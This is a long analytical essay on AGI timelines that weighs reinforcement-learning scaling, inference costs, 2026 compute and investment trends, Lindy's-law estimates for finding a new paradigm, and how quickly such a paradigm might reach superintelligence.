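A text shortage would make each additional order of magnitude of compute improve models less, but it would not stop scaling. Developers would presumably put more of their compute into video, or into reinforcement learning, in which models learn from their own attempts. The pace of progress would therefore depend heavily on how well reinforcement learning scales.

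### Learning from success and failure

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, thinks reinforcement learning scales badly. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), he writes that a model learning to predict text gets about three bits of information from each token. In reinforcement learning on a pass-or-fail task, the model writes out an entire attempt and gets at most one bit at the end. Attempts by early reasoning models ran to more than 10,000 tokens, and the hardest tasks OpenAI's o3 could manage probably took about a million. Ord concludes that reinforcement learning supplies between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information than text prediction for the same computation.

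In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord used graphs published by OpenAI to estimate the returns to scaling. Letting a model think for 100 times as long raises its score on a typical mathematics benchmark from about 20% to 80%. Getting the same improvement from reinforcement learning takes 10,000 times as much training. Ord guesses that a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning.

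The early gains from reinforcement learning were cheap because it began as a tiny part of the training budget. On Ord's illustrative numbers, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning from o1 to o3 would have raised the total training cost by only about a tenth. Once a company spends as much on reinforcement learning as on text prediction, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5. xAI seemed to have reached that point with Grok 4, and Ord thought in October 2025 that the other leading companies were not far behind.

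Ord gives two substantial caveats. One bit about whether a solution works may be more useful than many bits about the exact wording of a hasty internet comment. Developers can also give partial credit, which supplies more information per attempt.

The argument from information to scaling also has a gap. If reinforcement learning were always 10,000 times less efficient, every level of ability would take more compute, but each further tenfold increase in compute would still bring as much improvement as it does in text prediction. The returns get worse only if efficiency keeps falling as training continues. It may well keep falling, because longer tasks yield fewer bits per token, but nobody has shown that the fall is large enough to explain Ord's estimate.

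Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that Ord's estimate rests on little data. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the main graphs, and Ord had to read slopes from a handful of points. In a separate study at much smaller scales, an improved training method gained more than twice as much from each increase in compute as a standard one.

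After 80,000 Hours summarised Ord's argument in a podcast episode in January 2026, several AI researchers objected that it misses the main benefit of reinforcement learning. Older models almost never completed software tasks that take people more than about ten minutes, however much thinking time they had. Newer models can often complete tasks that take people hours, so more thinking time would not have replaced the training.

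### The price of thinking for longer

Companies pay for a model's training once, but they pay for its reasoning every time someone uses it. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord compared Anthropic's first reasoning model with the model he assumed it was built from. On three benchmarks, longer reasoning accounted for 63%, 82% and 92% of the improvement. The reasoning model was only slightly better when it used the same number of tokens as the earlier model.

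In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord then used a METR graph to estimate what AI costs to do an hour's worth of human work. At their cheapest, models cost between 40 cents and $40, compared with $120 for a software engineer. They cost far more near the limit of their abilities. On tasks at its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour and failed half the tasks. The prices METR used for OpenAI's models were estimates, and Ord suspected they were too high. He concluded that practical uses of AI would fall increasingly far behind METR's trend.

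His method probably overstates the cost. A model's 50% horizon depends partly on its successes at much longer tasks, so the budget needed to reach that horizon has to cover those tasks too. Dividing this budget by the horizon makes an hour of work look more expensive than it is. METR's data on individual attempts suggest that a model's successes at tasks near its horizon cost only about 3% of what a human would cost, and this share has not been rising.

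*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains why the share matters. If a model costs ten times as much because it does a job ten times as large, it is as good value as before, and this can continue indefinitely. AI eventually becomes uneconomic only if its cost rises relative to that of human labour. Redwood suspects that most of the progress in 2025 came from models doing larger jobs.

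The cost of a given ability also falls quickly, by 5–10x a year on Epoch AI's estimate, as chips improve and developers train smaller models to imitate larger ones. Scoring 27% on a set of hard mathematics problems took about 43 million tokens in April 2025. That December it took 5 million and cost about a third as much. At 10x a year, a job that costs $50,000 when AI first manages it would cost $500 two years later. Even if the first AGI cost ten times as much as a human worker, it should cost the same after a year or so.

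Progress did not visibly slow in 2026. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, which combines many benchmarks, has risen steadily by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Ord expected a noticeable slowdown only from 2027, so this doesn't refute him, but his cost estimates look like weaker grounds for long timelines than they did in 2025.

### The figures for 2026

Spending is keeping up with Nesov's steep path. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together invested less than $100 billion in 2021 and will invest an estimated $768 billion in 2026, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). Goldman Sachs puts worldwide AI investment in 2026 at about $1 trillion. A $140 billion training system in 2028 now looks affordable, since it would take less than a fifth of what those five companies are spending in 2026, but the $770 billion system for 2030 would take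 all of it.

Early signs also suggest that this spending is levelling off. According to Advisor Perspectives, its growth rate may have peaked. AskFuzz reports that Goldman forecasts AI investment will rise from 1.8% of US GDP in 2026 to 2.5% in 2027, but only to 2.8% in 2028. The share would grow by 39% in 2027 and 12% in 2028. Investment on this scale already takes up most of the operating profits of the big technology companies leading it, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

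Epoch AI explains that leading AI developers can expand their compute faster than the world's total grows, but only for a while. OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15–20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, they will use about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, they could keep quadrupling only if the world more than doubled its AI spending every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers that feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. It doesn't predict that compute growth will stop, because even on a flat budget companies would still add better chips every year.

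Whether Nesov's condition holds depends on revenue, which has grown much faster than a sceptic would have expected. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026 and was reportedly near $45 billion by May. It would have to grow another 17-fold to match the price of the $770 billion system. That would take about 15 months at Anthropic's 2025 growth rate of tenfold a year, or a little over two and a half years if revenue triples each year. Revenue is not profit, and no company of this size has kept up such growth for long. But it is no longer safe to assume that the money will run out in 2029.

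Investors are already betting that scaling won't be slow. Wachter (2026), in a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, calculated that if investors expect at least to break even, today's AI investment implies a boom that multiplies productivity by roughly 2.7. If they lose confidence in such a boom, spending could fall instead of levelling off.

The lead-time forecast has not been accurate so far. OpenAI's data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Outside forecasters expect both OpenAI and Anthropic to reach 5–6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. OpenAI also planned to spend about $50 billion on compute this year, roughly three times its 2025 spending, whereas Edelman and Ho started from growth of 2.2x and expected it to slow.

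Their estimates of construction times have held up better, since a gigawatt-scale data centre still takes about two years to build. But large projects can overlap, and some are ahead of the predicted dates. They expected Meta's Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now expects it to have more than twice the capacity of today's largest data centre by January 2028. Growth may slow in 2027, when power would grow by about 2.5x a year instead of 3x under OpenAI's internal forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts.

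### Why 2028 to 2032?

These constraints are why people often describe 2028 to 2032 as a decisive window for AGI. 80,000 Hours explains that AI has grown so quickly by taking chips, electricity and skilled staff from other uses. On current trends, AI will use a huge share of all three by 2032, leaving little more to take. Training a single new model might then cost $1 trillion or even $10 trillion, and investors would want strong evidence that it could replace human labour on a massive scale.

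The window up to 2032 is based on a forecast about inputs, not on an estimate of how much compute AGI requires. Those years are special only because developers will probably try more new orders of magnitude of compute in them than in the years that follow.

Missing the window would lower the hazard rate, the yearly chance that AGI arrives if it hasn't already. Suppose, again for illustration, that each further order of magnitude of effective compute has a 20% chance of being enough if the earlier ones weren't. If effective compute grows by 1.15 orders of magnitude a year, the hazard rate is about 23%. It falls to 14% if compute growth alone slows to 1.4x a year, and to 6% if algorithmic progress also slows in proportion.

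Even a 6% yearly chance adds up to 46% over ten years. 80,000 Hours likewise thinks that AGI would almost certainly still come after 2032, but through a slower grind of building more chip factories and better chips. (Reaching 2032 without AGI would also be a reason to reconsider the 20%, which is a separate adjustment.)

Progress after the window may be less steady than a constant hazard rate suggests. Nesov expects that if the boom fails, many AI companies will go bankrupt in the early 2030s, and investment will then recover from a lower level. But most of the data centres would remain, and researchers who found a method that needed much less compute could use them immediately.

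## If a new paradigm is needed, how long might it take to find?

If AGI needs a new idea, its arrival depends on when somebody has that idea. A company that commits to a gigawatt data centre today can expect to switch it on in about two years, but if it hires more researchers, nobody can say when they will find the idea.

If AGI needs a new learning method, the search for it can lengthen timelines even if scaling is fast, because years of work on the wrong method may not bring the right one any closer. If AGI needed only six more orders of magnitude of effective compute, developers would be halfway there after adding three. But suppose it needs a new method that researchers have the same chance of finding every year, with an average wait of ten years. If they have found nothing after five years, the average remaining wait is still ten years, even if LLMs have improved enormously in the meantime.

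A new paradigm wouldn't necessarily take long to find, because researchers might discover one next year. To estimate the time more precisely, a forecaster needs some idea of how often advances of this size occur.

### Lindy's law

In a May 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimated the wait from the time since earlier advances. The transformer was nine years old, so his median for the next advance of that size was about nine more years. Modern deep learning was sixteen years old, so his median for an advance of that size was another sixteen. His 25th percentiles were three and five years, respectively. He concluded that even people who think AGI needs a new paradigm should give a 25% chance that somebody will develop it within three to five years, which is about how long people who think LLMs can reach AGI expect it to take.

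The rule behind these numbers is Lindy's law, which says that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably go on lasting. Here the thing that lasts is the gap between two big advances. Alexander gives only the results, but they follow from a short calculation. Assume that today is a random moment in the gap, as likely to fall near the beginning as near the end, and that the last advance was *a* years ago. More than *t* further years remain only if the part of the gap already behind us is less than a/(a + t) of the whole. For a random moment, the chance of that is

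P(wait > t) = a/(a + t)

This equals one half when t = a, so the median wait is the age of the last advance. It equals three quarters when t = a/3, which gives Alexander's 25th percentiles. The formula also gives the percentiles that he left out:

| Last comparable advance | 25% chance within | 50% within | 75% within | 90% within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years | 81 years |
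| Modern deep learning (2010) | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years | 144 years |

The reasoning that gives a one-in-four chance of a transformer-sized advance by 2029 also gives a one-in-four chance that none arrives before 2053. For an advance the size of deep learning, the 2053 date becomes 2074. Alexander wanted to show that needing a new paradigm is no reason to relax. The chance of an early advance is enough to support that point, but his estimate is not a forecast that the wait will be short.

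The later half of the distribution extends so far because the yearly chance of success keeps falling. Nine years after the last advance, the chance of another one in the coming year is 10%. If nine more years pass without one, the chance drops to about 5%, because a long failure suggests that the problem is hard. If the yearly chance stayed constant and the median were still nine years, the cumulative chance of success would reach 90% after 30 years instead of 81.

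A very long tail makes sense for someone who knows only the age of the last advance, but people often know more than that. By 2025 the Riemann hypothesis had been open for 166 years, so the formula would have given it a 0.6% chance of being solved within the next year, and it was solved in 2026. One case chosen in hindsight can't refute a law about probabilities. But the formula missed here because mathematicians had acquired a new way of searching, which can't be inferred from a problem's age.

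### Comparable to what?

Small disagreements about the start dates hardly change these estimates. Byrnes says in *Foom & Doom 1* that LLMs did not exist in 2018 and that deep learning was still a backwater in 2012. Counting from those years lowers the medians to 8 and 14 years and barely changes the 25th percentiles.

The size of the missing advance matters far more. Alexander's list of landmarks runs from neural networks, in the 1950s, to chain of thought, the long written-out reasoning of 2024. If AGI needs only another idea like chain of thought, the median wait is two years. If it needs an idea as new as neural networks were, the median is about 70 years and the 25th percentile is about 23. The formula therefore gives medians from 2028 to the 2090s. Choosing among them requires knowing how big the missing idea is, which is what people disagree about.

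The assumption that today is a random moment is also questionable. Alexander dates the multi-layer perceptron, an early kind of neural network with several layers, to 1967, and modern deep learning to 2010. Someone who applied the law in 1968 would have expected the next advance in about a year, but it took 42. Someone who applied it in 2009 would have expected to wait another 42 years, but it took one. A person who picked a year at random from the gap would have done better on average. But people are asking about the next advance now because AI is changing so quickly, and it is not obvious whether that makes the present early or late in the current gap.

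The estimate could also be too long or too short for other reasons. It could be too long because people usually recognise a landmark method only years after it appears. ChatGPT, which Alexander counts as the transformer's first commercial success, came five years after the transformer. An equally important method could have appeared in 2023 in a paper that few people have read. In that case, the new paradigm has already been found and only needs to be developed.

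But an advance as big as the transformer may not be the one that AGI needs. Sceptics argue that the transformer itself did not supply the missing ability. If advances of that size arrive every nine years on average, and half of them would be enough, the average wait for one that works is 18 years. Alexander calls Lindy's law "a useful upper bound" on the wait because he expects a fast-growing field to advance faster than it did in the past. The chance that an advance is the wrong one could easily cancel out that extra speed, so the Lindy's law figure is better treated as a rough middle estimate.

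### More than one missing idea

AGI may need more than one discovery. Patel thinks continual learning is the main thing missing, while LeCun wants systems that understand the physical world, and both could be right.

If an idea takes *m* years to find on average and the hazard rate is constant, the chance of finding it within *t* years is 1 − e^(−t/m). For an average of ten years, the chance within five is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%. If AGI needs two such ideas and different people can look for them at the same time, the chance of finding both within five years is 0.39 × 0.39, or 15%.

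If nobody can start looking for one idea until somebody has found the other, it drops to 9%. This could happen if, for example, researchers can only work out how to keep a continually learning system stable over many years once they have such a system to study. There is also a happier possibility, in which two quite different ideas would each be enough:

| What AGI needs | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Average wait |
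|---|---|---|---|---|
| One idea | 39% | 63% | 86% | 10 years |
| Two, found in parallel | 15% | 40% | 75% | 15 years |
| Two, found in sequence | 9% | 26% | 59% | 20 years |
| Either of two | 63% | 86% | 98% | 5 years |

A second requirement cuts the five-year chance by more than half even in the parallel case, but lowers the twenty-year chance only from 86% to 75%. Whether one thing is missing or two therefore matters much more for a forecast of AGI by 2031 than for a forecast of AGI by 2046.

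The figures for two ideas assume that finding one doesn't change the chance of finding the other. A single insight might supply both, since a system that really learned from experience would presumably learn about physical objects too. In that case the 39% applies again. Treating every ability that sceptics say is missing as a separate discovery, and multiplying the probabilities, would make AGI look much further away than most of those sceptics think it is.

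### Five to twenty-five years

Byrnes guessed in 2025, without using a formula, that the discovery and the arrival of superintelligence were both "probably 5 to 25 years" away, or between 2030 and 2050. The same range covers both because he thinks superintelligence would follow the discovery within about two years.

He reminds readers who find the range too early that it took only five years to get from no LLMs in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023. That path required huge data centres and a large new pool of trained experts, and he thinks the next paradigm will not need to wait for either. At the high end of the range, the comparison is with deep learning, which went from a neglected area to the centre of the field in 13 years. He disagrees with the argument that the brain is so complicated that imitating it must take much longer than 25 years, but he doesn't rule it out.

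He tells readers who find it too late that 2050 is too soon for anyone to be confident, since hard ideas can stay undiscovered for a long time. He also doubts anyone will get there in under five years, judging by where researchers were in 2025 and how fast they were progressing.

Byrnes's examples support the low end less than they seem to. The transformer already existed in 2018, and neural networks had existed for half a century by 2012. Both cases show how fast an idea can grow once somebody has it, but not how long it takes to find one. They make five years plausible only if the right idea already exists in an early form. Byrnes may well believe this, because he thinks progress towards AGI depends on researchers who play with toy models and publish what they find.

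Byrnes is also more confident in his range than Lindy's law justifies. For an advance the size of deep learning, the law gives a 24% chance of a wait of less than five years, 37% of 5 to 25 years and 39% of a longer one. By "probably", Byrnes presumably means well over half. The extra confidence has to come from his own knowledge of neuroscience and machine learning, which outsiders can't easily check, particularly since he keeps part of his case private.

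### Would somebody have found it already?

One objection is that AI has been worth a lot of money for years, so some well-funded group would have found a much better method by now if one existed. Byrnes associates this argument with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects technology to advance fairly smoothly.

Byrnes concedes that a technology with enormous profit potential rarely makes a sudden leap that people could have made many years earlier, though he gives a few counterexamples, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. Causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations, was muddled for decades until Judea Pearl and others sorted it out with a framework that looks simple in hindsight.

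Nuclear chain reactions are a more doubtful example, as he admits, because nobody could have produced one before physicists understood the nucleus. But he uses this to support his argument, since a similar gap in understanding could be holding up the next paradigm without anyone being able to name it.

He relies most on the example of the human brain, a learning system that invented farming, science and rockets, so a method with those abilities exists. He thinks it must be fairly simple, because the brain's design fits in a small genome and changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. He also thinks most of these abilities come from the cortex, which is built from about 100 million similar units, and nobody understands how those units produce them.

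This is a good answer to anyone who says there is nothing left to find, but a weaker basis for predicting a date. Byrnes says that people have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to work out the brain's method without success. If the method certainly exists, their failure is evidence that it is hard to find. Even a simple idea can take a long time to find. A commenter on his post said that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern LLM, but that it took many years of research to get there.

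### The Riemann comparison

Byrnes also compared the missing paradigm to the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had proved when he wrote, even though a proof would bring a million dollars and permanent fame. He imagined a critic replying that companies would surely have solved it if they had spent billions on it, as they had on AI. He answered, "I dunno! Maybe!", and said much the same to the suggestion that such a hard problem must have a very complicated solution.

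On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, released a proof that he had made with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that it was correct. According to Torres (2026), in *No. 035*, it took months of repeated, expert-guided work. Alpöge decided where to look, starting in an easier area of mathematics and then moving to one in which he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude came up with a crucial suggestion near the end, as MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes. (METR's note on discovery quotes a much more hands-off attempt, by an employee who was not a mathematician. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless they describe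 different results. AI had already proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, by October, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported.)

Byrnes was right that there can be something to find even where clever, well-motivated people have long failed to find it. His imaginary critic was fairly close to right too, since a company with billions to spend did become involved, and the problem was solved the year after Byrnes wrote. The money went into a general tool rather than number theory, but the same tool can also be used in the search for a new paradigm.

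Torres quotes a number theorist who says the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. This particular proof was therefore out of reach for most of the 167 years it took to find, because the mathematics it uses did not exist. A new AI paradigm might also depend on work that isn't finished yet. That would explain why nobody has found it, but the wait could still be short, since the last of that work could be nearly done.

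It is too early to say whether the proof is elegant in hindsight, as Byrnes thought it might be. The version written out for people ran to more than 250,000 pages. But Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that within a week Anthropic had used Claude to cut the Lean version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Mathematicians expect to spend years extracting the ideas.

In one respect, the comparison makes finding a new AI paradigm look easier than it is. Mathematicians knew exactly what they had to prove, and the community needed only a day to confirm that Alpöge had proved it. But nobody can state the missing paradigm in advance, and a researcher who has the right idea may test it on a toy problem, get a mediocre result, and abandon it.

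Mathematics also shows how badly a forecast that assumes a constant hazard rate can fail. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) puts the historical pace at perhaps one landmark conjecture a decade. In ten days of November 2026, AI systems helped produce the Riemann proof, near-simultaneous proofs separating major algebraic complexity classes, and a steady stream of smaller results. A yearly rate estimated from the twentieth century would have been far too low. The same could happen in AI research, but in mathematics people still chose the problems and supplied the initial strategies, and choosing what to try may be most of the difficulty in finding a paradigm.

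### More researchers, in the same place

In most fields, Alexander says, ideas get harder to find as the number of researchers grows. The two effects roughly cancel, so big advances keep arriving at about the same intervals. He thinks they will come faster in AI because the number of people working on it has grown faster than in almost any other science.

His own list seems to support this. The gap from the multi-layer perceptron to deep learning was 43 years, and the gaps since have been seven, five and two years. But the recent entries are smaller steps, each building on the last, and someone drawing up the list in 2060 might leave out chatbots and chain of thought.

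Extra researchers may help, but they partly duplicate each other's work. Suppose the yearly chance of a discovery grows with the square root of the number of people looking. Four times as many people would then cut an average wait of ten years to five, and raise the chance of success within five years from 39% to 63%. But if all the newcomers work on LLMs and the missing idea lies elsewhere, the average wait stays at ten years.

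Chollet thinks the newcomers have made things worse. In 2024 he said that OpenAI "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" because its success drew the industry into LLMs (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). Nobody can check the number, because nobody can rerun the last few years without ChatGPT. A fall in the share of the field working on alternatives to LLMs would not be enough to make the claim right. If the field has tripled in size and that share has halved, one and a half times as many people are working on alternatives as before.

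Byrnes describes a more specific way LLMs could delay the discovery of a new paradigm. A new paradigm will struggle to attract attention or money until it does something that LLMs can't, and LLMs can already do a great deal. In 2012 a promising new method had to beat fairly weak competitors, but a method that starts out at the level of GPT-2 today looks like a waste of time. However, if Byrnes is right that the work consists mostly of cheap experiments on toy models, a few stubborn people may be enough.

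Alexander also expects the leading laboratories to avoid risky alternatives for as long as scaling works. If it stops working, he expects a few months of confusion while they try existing proposals, and then renewed progress. On this view, the hazard rate is low now but would be much higher after a stall. Suppose it is 3% a year until 2030 and 20% a year after that. The chance of a discovery by 2030 is 11%, compared with 33% at a constant 10% a year. By 2036, it is 73%, compared with 63%. Concentration on LLMs could therefore make an early discovery much less likely without much reducing the chance of one within a decade.

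This depends on at least one of the existing proposals working. If none does, the laboratories will again have to wait for a new idea, possibly with less money, since the stall that makes them look for alternatives would also frighten their investors.

Research is not concentrated entirely on scaling. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told an interviewer for CMSWire that his company can both scale up current methods and look for entirely new architectures "with maximum force". He has a commercial reason to pursue both. In another interview, transcribed by Versolexis, he said that the returns to scaling were still substantial but somewhat lower than at the start, and that laboratories able to invent new algorithms would have a growing advantage over the next few years.

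### What the heads of the laboratories expect

When Hassabis still put AGI five to ten years away, he told Axios that it would probably take one or two more breakthroughs on the level of the transformer (TeamDay, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*). In January 2026 he said that continual learning "has not been cracked yet" and that he also wanted better memory and more efficient use of the context window (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*).

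Hassabis has still shortened his forecast. In April he thought AGI was very likely within five years. By May, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he was saying four years or even less, because he had become more confident that the industry was on the right technical path. The Chinese-language 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) reports that his estimate was three to five years in June and two to three by October.

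If Hassabis still believed in the missing breakthroughs, his October date would imply about an even chance of finding them within three years. That requires an average wait of about four years if one idea is missing, or about 1.8 years each if two must be found in sequence. By Alexander's dates, nine years have passed since the last advance as big as the transformer. So Hassabis must think that such ideas now come much faster, that DeepMind already has one well under way, or that smaller improvements will be enough after all. His growing confidence in the current path fits the last two explanations better. He is in a position to know about unpublished work, but he also runs a company that benefits when people believe AGI is near.

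Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in March 2026 that he would bet that another architecture remains to be found, as big an improvement as the transformer was over LSTMs, the networks most language systems used before it. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus treats this as a retreat from Altman's statement fourteen months earlier that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. But Altman said only that a better architecture probably exists and that he would look for it. Someone who thinks LLMs are sufficient could say the same, since a more efficient design would still be useful.

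Patel's change of mind is more surprising, given how much weight he had put on continual learning. He now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If he still thinks current models lack something essential, he must expect somebody to find it within about three years.

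## Once found, how quickly would a new paradigm reach AGI?

A new learning method usually first appears as a small result, such as a paper showing that it outperforms other methods on a modest task. Researchers then have to find out whether the advantage lasts at larger scale and make the method run efficiently on the chips they have. They must then train very large systems with it and add the further training and tools that make such systems useful. If these steps take ten years, and nobody has found the method yet, AGI can't arrive before the late 2030s. If they take one year, most of the time until AGI will be spent finding the method.

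### From the transformer to ChatGPT

The transformer took five years to get from a paper to ChatGPT. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced it with translation models trained on a single machine with eight chips. The largest trained for three and a half days, using roughly 2 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. GPT-4, which OpenAI trained mostly in 2022, used about a million times as many.

Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten that most of those five years went into scaling up, and "we've already scaled up". If somebody invents a new paradigm in 2030, any leading lab willing to bet on it could quickly supply enough computing power to train a model the size of a human brain. He expects progress to resume where LLMs stopped and continue at the same rate. Extrapolating LLM progress might then give roughly the right date for AGI even if LLMs never reach it.

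A new paradigm would have a lot of room to grow immediately. Using all 100,000 chips of one of the biggest training systems of 2024 for three months provides about 320,000 times as much computation as using eight of the same chips for three and a half days. A sensible laboratory would scale up in stages, because many ideas stop working at larger scales. If each training run used 30 times as much computation as the last, the laboratory would need four runs, which would take 16 months if each took four months, which is only a guess.

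However, a shortage of computers doesn't fully explain the original five years. According to *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), record training runs grew from about 10²¹ operations to 10²⁴ between 2016 and 2022, excluding two Go programs far above the trend. So in 2017 somebody could have trained a transformer with 50 times the computation of the original. AI Impacts' *Interpreting AI compute trends* estimates that one of those Go programs, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, probably cost about $10 million. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in early 2019 for about $43,000, a figure Byrnes quotes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. The computers to train a much larger language model existed, but few people had good reason to think one would be worth $10 million.

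Some of the five years also went into further discoveries. In Alexander's own list of landmarks, the use of human feedback to turn text predictors into chatbots dates from 2022. That year, researchers also corrected a mistake about how to balance a model's size against the amount of text it trains on. Byrnes thinks the mistake lasted so long partly because finding it required many very large training runs. Today's data centres would make such work faster, but researchers would still have to do it.

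Persuading a laboratory to try the method at scale could be hard. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examined an estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Its experiments on small models could account for less than a tenfold gain. As the summary, *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, explains, most of the improvement came from innovations that help more as computation increases, including the transformer. The transformer's successor might look only slightly better than an LLM in a small test, and nobody would know how good it was until a company risked a lot of money on a large training run. After that, its lead could grow quickly with each larger run.

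### Byrnes's two years

Byrnes expects the final stage of a new paradigm's development to go much faster than it did for LLMs. In *Foom & Doom 1* he guesses that an AI with human-level ability and speed could be trained from scratch and run on about one consumer gaming chip. He estimates that training would take a thousandth of the computation LLMs used in 2022. Once the new method does anything that looks impressive and relevant to AGI, he expects only 0 to 30 person-years of research before superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. By his account, the same progress takes millions of person-years in the *AI 2027* scenario.

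In calendar time, he expects at most two years between the method seeming irrelevant to AGI and it being superintelligent. At the low end, a single training run might take it from clearly relevant to superintelligent within a week. He expects the developers to still be testing the system when this happens, so there would probably be no product for outsiders to notice.

Byrnes's two years and Alexander's five start at different points. Alexander counts from the paper that introduced the transformer. Byrnes counts from when the new method still seems irrelevant, which could be many years after its first paper, and he thinks most of the work comes before the method does anything impressive. Someone could agree with him about the last two years and still expect it to take fifteen years to get from the first idea to AGI.

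He bases his hardware estimate on the brain. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he estimates that 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ signals cross the brain's synapses each second, and that a computer needs no more than about one operation to do each signal's useful work. That gives at most 10¹⁴ operations a second. The RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card of the time, could do 8.3 × 10¹³. He gives a 75% probability that one such card could run a human-level AGI.

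Training would take more compute. Twenty years at 10¹⁴ operations a second is about 6 × 10²² operations, roughly 300 times less than GPT-4 used. That is close to his factor of a thousand, given how rough these numbers are. He expects researchers to use at least ten data-centre chips and to train a blank network to adult ability in a couple of weeks.

The 75% refers to the hardware needed three years after people widely know how to build such an AGI. The first one could be far less efficient. Byrnes's main worry is that researchers will miss some principle that saves the brain a great deal of computation, and will make up for it by brute force. Even if his thousandfold saving turned out to be no saving at all, the new method would need only as much computation as GPT-4 did in 2022. Several companies have far more than that, so the date may not change much. Whether a gaming chip is enough matters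 mainly for how many people could build AGI, which he puts in the tens of thousands.

### Why so little research?

Byrnes takes the human brain as a sign that such a method exists and would need little adaptation. Eight billion people have basically the same brain design, and none of them needs a new kind of brain to do industrial design. A person operating an unfamiliar robot improves within hours. An AI with the same ability would not need the separate engineering, training data and practice environments that companies now produce for each kind of work.

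He also thinks that once researchers understood in outline how the brain learns, they could get unstuck by looking up the details in some 100,000 neuroscience papers that nobody can currently piece together. Getting beyond human ability should then be fairly easy, since they could add artificial neurons, run them faster, or make copies that share what they learn.

Byrnes's favourite comparison is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi. Unlike an LLM, which imitates human text, AlphaZero started from random moves and learned only by playing against itself. He argues that with such a method, the hard part is reaching the level of a skilled human, and that the same learning process then continues past that level with more training and little new research.

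AlphaZero trained quickly. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) used 5,000 specialised chips to generate its self-play games. It overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training, and AlphaGo Lee, an earlier version of DeepMind's Go program, after eight. They used essentially the same algorithm and settings for chess, shogi and Go, but trained a separate network for each.

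But those hours measure how long a finished algorithm took to train. DeepMind had already built AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero, and AlphaZero is a more general version of AlphaGo Zero. Board games also have exact rules and a clear result, and a computer can play them as fast as its hardware allows. The comparison shows that a learning method can pass human level without slowing down much at that point. It is weak evidence of how many years researchers would need to produce a method that can do the same in the real world.

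### Greenblatt's reply

Greenblatt argues in a comment on Byrnes's post that weaker versions of any new paradigm will come first. Early versions might be a thousand times less efficient than the brain, so developers would first get useful results on very large computer clusters. They could also combine the new method with LLMs, or train it on human text as well as on its own experience. He expects somebody to have a much larger system that automates big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip.

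He also disputes the lesson from games. Chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the range of human ability, and programs that relied on human games and rules of thumb came fairly close to the best players. For AlphaGo Zero, he estimates that each tenfold increase in computation added 2 to 4 standard deviations of human skill. He places a skilled player 2 standard deviations above the median and strongly superhuman play 7.5 above it, so going from one to the other would take roughly 30 to 300 times more computation.

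In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Greenblatt explains that he read the rate off a graph of one training run. He warns that it is only a best guess, because nobody has published a proper comparison of separate runs of different sizes. For AI systems around the level of top human experts, he expects a slower rate of about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. At that rate, the same improvement would take nearly 40,000 times more computation. He bases the slower rate largely on the exam and coding scores of OpenAI's language models, so Byrnes can fairly object that the evidence is about the paradigm he expects to be replaced.

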